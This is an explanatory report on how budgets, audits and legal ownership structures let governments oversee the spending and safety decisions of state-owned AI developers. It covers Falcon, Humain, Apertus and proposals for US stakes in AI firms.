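# Financial and audit oversight of government-owned AI developers

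## What is a government-owned AI developer, and who watches its money?

A government-owned AI developer is a state-owned or state-controlled body that trains AI models or substantially modifies existing ones. Most are research institutes or groups inside public universities, though the richest is a company. A private laboratory answers to investors for its spending, while a state laboratory usually answers to a ministry, and through it to a legislature and the state's own auditor. These overseers can already demand to know what public money bought, but it is much less certain that they can also learn how a model behaves or why its developers thought it fit to release.

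The category of government-owned AI developers overlaps with "public AI", which has several definitions. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provision and govern. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on openness and public purpose, and ranks projects on six levels of "publicness". Its example of the second-highest level is OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit. The institute is outside the scope of this report because no government owns it, but a state company that sold access to a closed model would be included.

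Control is harder to establish than ownership. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) sorts state involvement into four forms. A government can buy or accept AI resources from private firms, fund a network of universities and research bodies, act through investment funds and state-owned companies, or build and run AI services itself. The first form produces no government-owned developer. The third produces doubtful cases, because a state may have great influence over a technology firm without owning it, as Sitaraman and Parek observe of China. Public-sector accountants use a test for control that also works here. They ask whether the state can direct a body's main activities and also gains or loses from the results.

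### The developers in late 2026

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models. TII (2026) describes itself as the applied research pillar of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body whose secretary general also advises the country's president. Its recent models are small. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. In October the institute released three more models, including a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to Al Bayan's *Technology Innovation Institute launches "Falcon Emirati" and Arabic AI models*. A second Abu Dhabi laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models at the state-founded Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, released six models in September along with their training data and code, according to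 The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

Humain is a government-owned AI developer in Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51 percent, and the state-controlled oil company Aramco has held the other 49 percent since November 2026. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* puts Aramco's cash contribution during 2026 at about $2.6 billion, plus computing and AI assets. Humain develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. It received the money as shareholders' capital rather than through an annual budget, which strongly affects who can examine it. An analyst quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) said the deal may show the state aligning its energy, finance and technology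 institutions behind one industry, or may only move financial risk from one state-controlled institution to another without proving that the business works.

Switzerland has no such company. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the funding included over 10 million GPU hours on the centre's Alps supercomputer, money from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, and contributions from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom. A GPU hour is one hour on one of the graphics processors that train AI models. The cash funding is 20 million francs for 2025–2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Version 1.5 came out in July 2026, and by October the team was training version 2.0 for release in 2027, according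 to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

Sieker and colleagues give Spain's ALIA, which the publicly owned Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads, as an example of their highest level, with public data, models and computing. Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* contrasts the Gulf states with India, which has mostly provided grants and subsidised computing instead of taking shares in firms. But India also has a public developer, BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that the science ministry began funding in 2024 to build models for Indian languages.

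### What the money buys

Developers first train a model by running huge quantities of text through thousands of processors while software adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the text well. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a special task. Finally, they release it, either as a service they host or as a file of parameters that anyone can download.

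The first step usually takes most of the compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or change a model. Apertus is unusual in that its developers published how many GPU hours they used. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimated that the main run for the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, took around 6 million GPU hours. They called this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. They also judged that a team with a working set-up could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads, which is roughly 8.8 million GPU hours, or nearly 50% more. An estimate of the model's cost therefore depends on whether it includes idle and wasted hours.

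Auditors must also decide how to value a GPU hour. At an illustrative two francs per hour, the Swiss programme's 10 million hours would be worth 20 million francs, as much as the ETH Board's cash contribution. At that rate, an auditor who counted only the cash would miss half of the public contribution.

Fine-tuning generally costs far less, because somebody has already paid for the underlying model. Al Bayan reported that the Abu Dhabi institute built its Emirati-dialect model this way, from an earlier Falcon model, using local texts and synthetic data. Releasing a model costs little if the developer publishes it as a file, but a developer that hosts it as a service has to pay for compute for as long as people use it.

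### One million through the budget

A hypothetical institute needs a million to cover part of the price of a training run. Its director requests the money from the sponsoring ministry, which funds the developer and answers for it to the legislature, often a year or more before the run would begin. The ministry's officials negotiate with the finance ministry, and the government puts whatever remains of the request into its draft budget. The legislature then passes an appropriation, which is permission to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose within a stated period.

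An appropriation only permits spending. The finance ministry or a central budget office then releases the money, often in portions, and the sponsoring ministry passes the institute its share. This share may be ring-fenced, meaning the institute may spend it only on a named purpose.

The next step is commitment, when an authorised official at the institute signs a contract for the processors. From then on, the state must pay if the supplier delivers, although no cash has moved. Oversight of an AI project should focus on this step, because a developer may reserve computing capacity months before a run starts. A finance official who first looks at the project when the invoice arrives will be too late to influence the choice. Payment follows once staff have matched the invoice to the contract and the delivery.

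The institute draws up its accounts after the year ends. The public audit institution, the state's independent external auditor, then examines the accounts or reviews the spending behind them. A committee of the legislature may also call the responsible officials to a hearing. The model may have been in use for a year by the time these checks take place.

The United States and the United Kingdom divide the work like this for an ordinary government department or agency:

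| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The agency applies to the Office of Management and Budget; the President sends a budget to Congress | The department negotiates with the Treasury, which puts spending estimates before the House of Commons |
| Appropriation | Congress passes an appropriation act and the President signs it | Parliament passes a Supply and Appropriation Act |
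| Release | The Office of Management and Budget apportions the money; the agency allots it internally | The Treasury issues cash once the Comptroller and Auditor General has authorised it |
| Commitment | An authorised agency official signs the contract and the agency records an obligation | The department signs, with Treasury consent above set limits |
| Payment | The agency certifies the bill; the Treasury pays it in most cases | The department pays |
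| Accounts | The agency prepares financial statements | The department's accounting officer, usually its top civil servant, signs the accounts |
| Audit | The agency's inspector general or a hired firm audits the statements; the Government Accountability Office audits the whole government's and reviews programmes | The Comptroller and Auditor General audits, with the staff of the National Audit Office |
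| Hearing | Appropriations and oversight committees | The Public Accounts Committee |

Real developers depart from this path. The Swiss team received much of its support as computing time on the Alps supercomputer, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the supercomputing centre under a numbered project. Public money had already bought the machine, and the decision that mattered for Apertus was the later one about who could use it. At Humain, the shareholders and the board replace the legislature for most of these steps, and how much a state auditor may see depends on the company's legal form.

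### Checks before, checks after

An ex ante control is a check made before money is committed or spent. Examples include the finance ministry's scrutiny of the request and a rule that the ministry must approve any contract above a certain price. A stage gate is an ex ante control within a project, which must win approval before it gets the next part of its money. For instance, a ministry could pay for a small trial model first and hold back the funds for the full run until it had seen the results. An ex post control is an examination after the money has been spent. The invoice check falls between the two because it comes before payment but after the contract has bound the state to pay.

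Audits are the main control after money is spent, and they come in three kinds. In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether the accounts are fairly stated, for example whether the institute recorded its computing contract at the right value and in the right year. The auditor looks only for material errors, meaning those whose size or nature should matter to users of the accounts. If an institute spends 200 million a year and the auditor sets the materiality threshold at one percent of that, errors below 2 million will not normally change the audit opinion, though a smaller fraud may still be material because it is fraud.

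In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether spending followed the law and the rules. Here, that would include whether the institute let suppliers compete for the contract and whether it spent ring-fenced training money on training.

The third kind, the performance audit, examines whether a body uses its resources economically, efficiently and effectively. The auditor might ask whether the institute overpaid for processors or left them idle, but effectiveness is harder to judge. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads and found real-world uses a year after its launch, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Whether that counts as success depends on what the state was paying for, and an auditor can conclude little without a clear objective to measure against.

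None of the three has to examine the model's behaviour. A safety decision is a decision to train, test, restrict, release, pause or withdraw a model in view of the harm it could do. The Apertus team made one when it published its models' parameters for anyone to download, with a warning that the models might still produce toxic or false output and that users should test them further before deployment. The accounts could be perfect and the contracts lawful even if the decision to release was unwise. To judge that decision, someone outside the team would have to test the models and read the reasons for releasing them. Safety oversight is this outside examination of a model's behaviour and of the developer's safety decisions. A performance auditor can do something close to it if the state has made safety one of the developer's objectives.

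### The best models are private

The most capable models of 2026 come from private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. State developers mostly work at a smaller scale. When TII announced Falcon H1R, it compared the model with open models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia with 14 to 47 billion parameters. According to Blick, the Swiss team is building Apertus 2.0 to be the largest model its own infrastructure can train.

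Public auditors have not had a state-owned frontier AI laboratory to examine. The available evidence about financial control comes from smaller public AI programmes and from state bodies that run supercomputers, nuclear sites and space missions. These are reasonable comparisons because their specialists also spend large sums on things their overseers only partly understand, and their records can show whether a funding gate delayed a project or whether managers acted on an audit. They are a poor guide to the models themselves because, unlike a reactor, a model can be copied in minutes and its behaviour changed with a short fine-tuning run.

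Government ownership could yet extend to frontier AI developers. According to Modern Diplomacy, President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that the White House was discussing a stake in OpenAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for the government to acquire half of the leading AI companies, with voting rights and board seats.

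## How does the form of state ownership change what auditors may see?

A government-owned AI developer's legal form largely determines which auditor can examine it and which records that auditor can demand. A ministry's own AI team has to open its files to the public audit institution, while a company in which the state holds a few shares may not have to give that institution any access. The table shows the usual rules for five legal forms in the United States and the United Kingdom, although individual statutes make exceptions.

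| Form | Who approves the budget | Who audits | Can the auditor demand documents? | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit inside a ministry | The legislature, within the ministry's appropriation | The public audit institution; in the US, also an inspector general | Yes, by statute | The ministry's accounts, where the unit may not appear separately |
| Public research body | The ministry sets a grant; the body's board divides it | The public audit institution, or a firm | Usually, by statute | The body's own annual report and accounts |
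| Government laboratory run by a contractor | The legislature funds the ministry, which approves the laboratory's spending | The ministry's inspector general and the public audit institution | Yes, by statute and under the contract | The ministry's accounts and its appraisals of the contractor |
| Wholly owned state company | The company's board, often with the ministry's consent | A commercial firm or an inspector general; sometimes the public audit institution | It depends on the law governing the company | Annual accounts, if a statute or stock-exchange rules require them |
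| Partial stake in a private firm | The firm's board | A commercial firm that the company hires | Only records of the state's holding, unless a contract, subpoena or special law goes further | What securities law requires, which is little for an unlisted firm |

### Ministries, institutes and contractors

When an AI developer is a unit inside a ministry, the ministry's auditor has the legal right to inspect its files but can easily overlook it, because the unit has no accounts of its own. Suppose the ministry spends 15 billion a year and the auditor sets materiality at one percent. The threshold is then 150 million, so an AI unit with a budget of 50 million could misreport all of it without changing the audit opinion.

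A public research body has separate accounts, so the threshold falls to match its size. The Swiss Federal Audit Office audits ETH Zurich and EPFL, the universities that developed the Apertus models. The supercomputing centre that supplied the GPU hours belongs to ETH Zurich, so the same auditor can examine both the supercomputer and the people who used it. In India, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads the BharatGen consortium. The Institutes of Technology Act of 1961 gives the national auditor the right to demand the institute's books, vouchers and other papers and to inspect its offices. That right does not automatically extend to the consortium's other members.

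Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, where researchers work on a family of scientific language models called AuroraGPT. Congress gives the money to the department, which reimburses each contractor for its allowable costs. For years the department's inspector general relied mainly on the contractors' own internal auditors to check those costs, but in 2021 it began moving to independent audits.

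The department's standard contract makes most of the records that a laboratory creates government property. The contractor owns others, including certain personnel files, legal advice and correspondence with its corporate headquarters. Government auditors may inspect both kinds, but freedom-of-information requests generally cover only the records that the government owns. For example, a laboratory director's letter to the parent company about whether to release a model would probably be available to an auditor but not to a journalist.

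### The US rules for government corporations

By 1945 the US government owned dozens of corporations, many of them created to deal with the Depression and the war, and Congress had weak control over their spending. That year, the Government Corporation Control Act brought them into the federal budget and made them subject to audit without turning them into ordinary departments. Congress has since amended the act, most importantly in 1990, and it now has three main parts.

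Each wholly owned corporation must send the President a "business-type budget" every year. This is a forecast of the corporation's income, spending, assets, borrowing and need for new public capital, alongside the previous year's actual results. It is not a list of permitted expenses, and the law requires it to be flexible enough for the corporation to carry on its business. The President passes the budget to Congress, which can limit how the corporation uses its funds. A federal AI company under these rules could move money from salaries to compute during the year without asking Congress first, unless Congress had set a limit.

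The corporation's inspector general carries out an annual financial audit or chooses an outside firm to do it. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), may review that audit or conduct a new one, and the corporation must hand over the books, files and other records that he considers necessary.

The corporation must also send Congress a management report within 180 days of the end of its financial year. The report contains the financial statements, the auditor's report and management's statement on internal controls (the procedures that prevent error and fraud). None of these items requires the corporation to describe how its products behave, so an AI company could comply fully without mentioning a failed safety test.

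The Act also covers "mixed-ownership" corporations, which have both public and private owners. They are subject to the audit and management report requirements but do not have to submit a business-type budget. The Act applies only to corporations that Congress has named in it. If the government acquired half of a private AI laboratory, the laboratory would not have these duties until Congress added it to the list or wrote similar duties into another law. A separate provision forbids agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as a federal agency unless a law specifically authorises it.

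### The OECD's standard for state companies

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its non-binding *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. The guidelines mainly recommend that state-owned companies meet the same accounting, disclosure and audit standards as companies listed on a stock exchange. An independent external auditor should examine the accounts every year, even if the state also carries out its own inspections, and internal auditors should report to the board.

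The Guidelines also recommend that state-owned companies disclose information that matters less in a private firm, such as financial help from the state, dealings with other state bodies, and the cost of any public-policy tasks the government assigns them. These disclosures would be revealing for an AI developer, because free time on a national supercomputer is a form of state help, and a company whose main customers are ministries may look commercially healthier than it is. Companies should also disclose material foreseeable risks, which could include the risk that a model causes serious harm, but management makes the first judgement about which risks are material.

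A minority stake generally falls outside the OECD Guidelines unless it gives the state effective control. The Guidelines are therefore most relevant to a company like Humain, which Saudi state institutions wholly own, although Saudi Arabia is not an OECD member.

### Audit without freedom of information

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) shows that auditors can have access to a state body that is exempt from public information requests. Parliament created ARIA in 2022 to fund ambitious research, with an initial budget of £800 million. It is more a funder than a developer, and mostly pays outside teams, including some working on AI safety. Parliament left it off the list of bodies that must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small agency that needed to move fast. Opponents replied that DARPA, the American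 defence research agency on which ministers modelled ARIA, answers such requests.

Parliament kept the external audit of ARIA. The agency must send its annual accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who certifies them and reports to Parliament. He may also carry out performance audits, with a legal right to the documents he reasonably requires.

The auditor can therefore read papers that a citizen cannot request, but his access does not replace public access. He chooses his own subjects, may not look at a given programme for years, and publishes his conclusions but not the files behind them. Someone who suspected that a funded team had ignored a warning could not request the correspondence from ARIA. They could request it from the sponsoring ministry, which remains under the Freedom of Information Act, but would get at most what the ministry held. If a government gave a state AI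 laboratory the same exemption, an auditor who asked could see its safety decisions, but most other people could not.

### China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia

China's Audit Law allows the National Audit Office and its local counterparts to audit state-owned companies and companies controlled through state capital. Auditors may demand documents and electronic data. The head of the office reports each year to the legislature's standing committee in a public document that often describes problems by type without naming the bodies responsible.

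Stock-exchange rules add further oversight for some Chinese developers. China Telecom, a state-owned operator that trains the TeleChat language models, is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so it publishes accounts audited by a commercial firm. But its revenue exceeds 500 billion yuan a year, so the cost of a training run would be hard to find in those accounts.

Chinese public money also reaches AI firms through minority investments. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a finding that, among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital, 71 percent received the government's money first. These investments often carry some decision-making rights, so the size of the state's shareholding may understate its influence.

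In Abu Dhabi, the 2008 law that set up the emirate's Accountability Authority covered government bodies and companies at least half owned by the emirate. The Technology Innovation Institute fits that description because it belongs to a government research council. But the authority answers to the emirate's leadership, and there is no elected legislature to question the institute's director about an audit.

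Saudi Arabia's General Court of Audit may audit ministries, public bodies and companies with state capital, and it submits its annual report to the king. Humain's two shareholders, the Public Investment Fund and Aramco, also publish their own accounts. The fund reports on its whole portfolio, and Aramco must tell the stock market about important transactions. But Aramco's cash contribution to Humain is less than half a percent of Aramco's assets, so its auditors have little financial reason to study how Humain trains models. In all three countries, a legal power to audit is not evidence that auditors have used it on an AI developer.

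### What the US government sees as a shareholder

The US government has recently become a large investor in private companies, mostly chipmakers, mining firms and quantum computer makers. In *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, Hillman (2026) counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion between January 2025 and July 2026. His deal counts for each agency add up to 41, presumably because some deals involved more than one agency.

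Two of these holdings show that ownership and control can be separate. *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, Asianet Newsable's summary of a Fortune investigation, reports that the government owns about 10 percent of Intel but has no board seat. At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share", a special share that lets it veto moves such as taking the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing plants early. It can also appoint one independent director, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (2026). Neither holding clearly meets the accountants' test for control, because the government gains or loses money on Intel without directing it, and has no comparable investment in U.S. Steel. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still called the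 steel vetoes tantamount to nationalisation.

The Intel stake also shows how little a financial audit of a shareholding needs to cover. The Commerce Department paid $8.9 billion for the shares and later recorded them on its books at about $42 billion. An auditor can confirm the later figure from the number of shares and the market price, without learning anything about Intel's factories. A stake in OpenAI could be audited the same way, with no knowledge of the company's models.

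Even the basic record of these stakes is poor. No agency keeps a consolidated ledger of them, according to Asianet Newsable, and the gain on Intel appears in no federal budget document because the budget rules treat a share purchase as a one-off expense. In Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, Hillman said that Washington had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Congress authorised the large shareholdings that the government acquired in the 2008 bank rescues and created a special inspector general to monitor them, but there is no equivalent for the present portfolio.

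An agency's inspector general can subpoena a private company's records needed to examine the agency's own programmes. Under many large federal contracts, GAO can also examine the contractor's records of the work. The government may therefore be able to inspect more of an AI company's records as its customer than as the owner of a tenth of its shares.

### Half of a company, or a twentieth

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the government 50 percent, so a company with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million. It would owe the government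 more shares whenever it issued further shares to employees or investors.

The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the shares and choose as many company directors as the shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

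The text that Sanders released provides for much less inspection. It doesn't require an audit of the companies or the fund, or give the commission or a public auditor access to a company's documents. Under existing law, GAO and the Treasury's inspector general could use their general powers to examine the fund and the commission, because both would sit within the Treasury. The tax code also already requires the Treasury to report to Congress each year on trust funds of this type. But an audit of the fund would cover only the fund's own records.

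That audit would itself be difficult. OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, so half would be worth $426 billion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, or about $21 billion for OpenAI alone, but would not require the fund to sell shares to raise the money. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. The Treasury would value unlisted shares itself, using a recent sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Auditors would probably spend much of their time on that estimate.

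The bill would require the commission to publish a complete record of its shareholder votes at least every quarter. But shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's charter, and hardly ever on whether to release a model. Managers, and sometimes the board, make safety decisions.

The U.S. Senate text seems to contain a drafting error. Its annual report would describe the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another provision bars anyone who serves on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the text would leave the report with no one's positions to describe. Even if Congress corrected this to cover the directors the fund chooses, the report would have to leave out material information that the company had not made public.

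One clause would require a company with other lines of business to separate its AI business within 90 days. The clause doesn't mention auditors, but it might help them. Google's AI laboratory is currently part of a much larger group, where the cost of a training run is combined with other spending in the group's accounts. A separate AI company would need its own books, which the fund's directors could read.

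OpenAI's own idea is far more modest. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that the company was in early talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. Under the plan, other leading AI companies would give similar stakes to a body resembling the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. People familiar with the talks thought the plan might need an act of Congress. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* traces the idea to a 2025 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

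OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives shareholders and directors different inspection rights. A shareholder with a proper purpose can ask for a limited set of records, which the state legislature narrowed in 2025, mainly annual financial statements, board minutes and papers given to the board. A 5 percent shareholder might learn what the board had heard about a dangerous model, but would struggle to get test results that the board never received. The shareholder could negotiate for more access in the agreement that created the stake, but no terms of such an agreement are public.

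A half-owner's main advantage is access through its directors, who may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job. That would include examining internal safety tests before a vote on a release. However, directors are not auditors and generally have to keep what they learn confidential, so the government's representatives on the board could know that a model had failed a test while GAO and Congress did not.

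### The case for public shares, and where it stands

Sanders's best argument is about power more than money. He told Roll Call that public control of voting shares would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". A large shareholder can object to a lawful plan because it is unwise, whereas a regulator usually has to show that a company has broken a rule. A 5 percent stake would not give the public this control, but if companies gave it voluntarily, it would spread some of the gains and avoid the constitutional challenge that the Congressional Research Service thinks the 50 percent transfer might face.

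Critics object to the same power. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the government becomes a referee with a personal stake in the teams. That conflict matters more when the government also judges safety. Sanders's bill tries to limit political interference by allowing the President to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The existing stakes offer less reassurance, since President Trump has described the U.S. Steel golden share as one "which I control". The bill also does not ensure that an outside auditor will see how the government uses that power. Congress could give GAO access to AI developers' safety records without acquiring any shares, which would be more direct if inspection were the only goal.

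Neither proposal had become a settled plan by the autumn of 2026. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not joined the talks, and the Congressional Research Service found that no details of the White House's discussions were public as of that month. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a separate bill to ban superintelligence and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems.

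Democrats won control of Congress in November, and DeHaven told CBS News that he expects them to investigate the government's existing stakes. According to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, several former Biden officials want to replace the improvised portfolio with a formal investment fund, and one of them, Daleep Singh, has called for a fund accountable to Congress. Cato warns that a formal fund could make government ownership permanent. Creating the fund would also give Congress an opportunity to write the audit and document-access clauses that the current stakes and S. 4825 lack.

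## How can a budget constrain an AI lab before it spends?

Ex ante controls, which apply before money is spent, can limit what an AI developer does long before an audit, because a large training run is expensive and the developer usually cannot start one without the money. They have less effect on decisions that cost little, such as publishing a finished model.

### Purpose, amount and time

US law restricts what an agency may buy with an appropriation, how much it may commit and when. The purpose statute, which dates from 1809, allows an agency to use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. If the appropriation does not mention an expense, GAO asks whether the expense reasonably serves the stated purpose, whether any law prohibits it, and whether Congress has provided other money for it.

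Suppose Congress gives a federal laboratory $80 million "to develop scientific language models". The laboratory could rent processors and pay for safety tests, since testing is a reasonable part of development, but the wording would not require it to run any. It probably could not build a targeting system for the army. If the appropriation were instead "for artificial intelligence research", the laboratory could build almost any model.

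Congress can also ban spending on a particular activity, even one that costs little. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials anyway, and GAO found that it had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that the ban intruded on the President's control of diplomacy. Congress could similarly bar a government-owned lab from using any funds to publish a model before an outside team had tested it. Uploading the model would cost almost nothing, but the ban would still apply because public money pays the salaries of the staff who would do it.

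Under the Antideficiency Act, federal officials may not commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or commit it before Congress has appropriated it. They also may not make open-ended promises, such as agreeing to cover a cloud supplier's legal losses without a cap. Knowingly breaking the act can bring up to two years in prison, though nobody appears to have been imprisoned for it. A more realistic deterrent is that the agency's head must report every violation to the President and Congress. Because the act binds federal officials, it affects a contractor-run laboratory mainly through the sum that the Department of Energy has committed to the contract.

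Most appropriations also have a time limit. One-year money must pay for that year's genuine needs, so an agency generally cannot use it in September to stock up on what it will need the following spring. Once the year ends, the agency can use the money to pay bills under existing contracts for another five years, but not to make new commitments. The deadline can encourage hurried spending, but it also forces the agency to return to Congress regularly to explain why it needs more.

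### Paying in instalments

After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions it, usually by quarter or by project. OMB could use apportionment as a stage gate by releasing $20 million of the $80 million for small trial models and holding the other $60 million until it had reviewed the results. An official who spends more than the apportioned amount violates the Antideficiency Act and can face legal penalties, even if the appropriation still has money in it.

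However, the executive can abuse this power. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars it from withholding money merely because it disagrees with Congress's policy, except briefly while Congress considers a formal request to cancel the funds. In 2020, four months after the hold had ended, GAO found that OMB had broken this law by withholding about $214 million in military aid to Ukraine. The executive could also withhold money from a laboratory whose safety team had embarrassed the White House, and a ruling months later would not restore a lost slot on a supercomputer.

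Congress can set its own conditions by withholding part of an appropriation until an agency delivers something. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Defense Secretary's office until the department handed over unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. Choosing the travel budget was clever because the loss fell on the officials who had the video rather than on a programme that Congress wanted to continue. Congress could similarly withhold part of the budget for an AI laboratory's leadership until the laboratory delivered a safety report, while still funding the people doing the tests.

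The Constitution limits such conditions. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can require an agency to deliver a report before it spends, but cannot make the money depend on a committee approving the report. A poor report may therefore satisfy the condition. Congress could also require test results from a named outside body. It could even require the model to pass, but requiring a pass would give the laboratory a reason to argue for an easy test or train the model specifically for it.

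### Treasury consent in the UK

HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which revised the government's main rulebook on public money, makes clear that a British department can have money in its budget and still lack approval to spend it. All spending formally needs Treasury consent, but in practice the Treasury gives each department a delegated limit, below which the department can approve projects itself. Above that limit, the department must send the Treasury a business case, which explains why the project deserves the money, what the alternatives are and what might go wrong.

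The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds most of Britain's public computing for research. In November 2025, its limits for a single project were £30 million for day-to-day spending and £300 million for capital (mostly long-lived assets), according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025). The Treasury compares these limits with a project's whole-life cost, including any options. A £10 million computing contract with an option to buy another £25 million of computing would count as £35 million.

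Whether a project needs consent can depend more on how its spending is classified than on its size. Under those limits, DSIT would have needed consent for a £100 million training run that counted as day-to-day spending, but probably not for one that counted as capital. Spending that sounds day-to-day can still count as capital. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), the government classes all spending by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), its main research funder, as capital, even routine maintenance.

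Some projects need Treasury consent however little they cost. The Treasury never delegates approval of spending that is novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector. A state laboratory's first attempt at a frontier model would probably qualify. The department's accounting officer must identify such cases, and the National Audit Office checks that judgement during the annual audit. Departments also need consent for steps that make a later refusal awkward, such as announcing a preferred supplier before anyone has approved the business case.

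HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026) relaxes controls on ordinary projects, with higher limits for most departments from April and fewer cases needing specific consent. In exchange, Treasury officials will participate more in departments' internal committees. More of the checking will therefore happen inside departments, where thresholds also vary. DSIT (2026) puts its own projects in the top tier of oversight if they cost at least £100 million over their lives, but the threshold for projects run by its public bodies is £500 million. A £400 million training programme at such a body would fall below that threshold, but DSIT's investment committee could still place it in the top tier because of its risk.

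Ministers have even less direct control over the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies through a government-owned company. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a minister explains that an independent committee will make the vast majority of investment decisions, under authority delegated by the company's board. Ministers can shape the fund's strategy, but it mostly lacks the usual safeguard of a department approving each large commitment.

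### When an official objects

A department's accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Each proposal must be regular (lawful and properly authorised), proper, feasible and good value for money. If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails any of these tests, the accounting officer asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Since 2011, the government's default has been to publish these orders unless the matter must stay confidential, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*.

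In 2020 the business department's acting permanent secretary asked the minister for a direction before the government put $500 million into OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. She warned that the state could lose all the money. The minister gave the direction, and the purchase went ahead. A direction moves responsibility for the spending to the minister but doesn't prevent the spending. In most cases, the public also learns that a senior official objected.

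An accounting officer would find it harder to object to an AI project on safety grounds alone, since safety is not one of the four tests. She could argue that a model too dangerous to release would be poor value, or that the team could not finish testing it in the time available. She could also object if the project broke binding safety rules that the government had adopted for its own models. Without such rules, a dangerous project that was lawful, affordable and likely to work might give her no grounds to ask for a direction.

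### Ring-fenced money for safety

A legislature can reserve money for safety. In an $80 million appropriation, Congress could require that "not less than $8 million" go to safety testing. The laboratory could not then spend that money on a larger training run, even if it fell behind a rival. The requirement must be in the act itself, because instructions that are only in a committee's report do not legally bind the agency.

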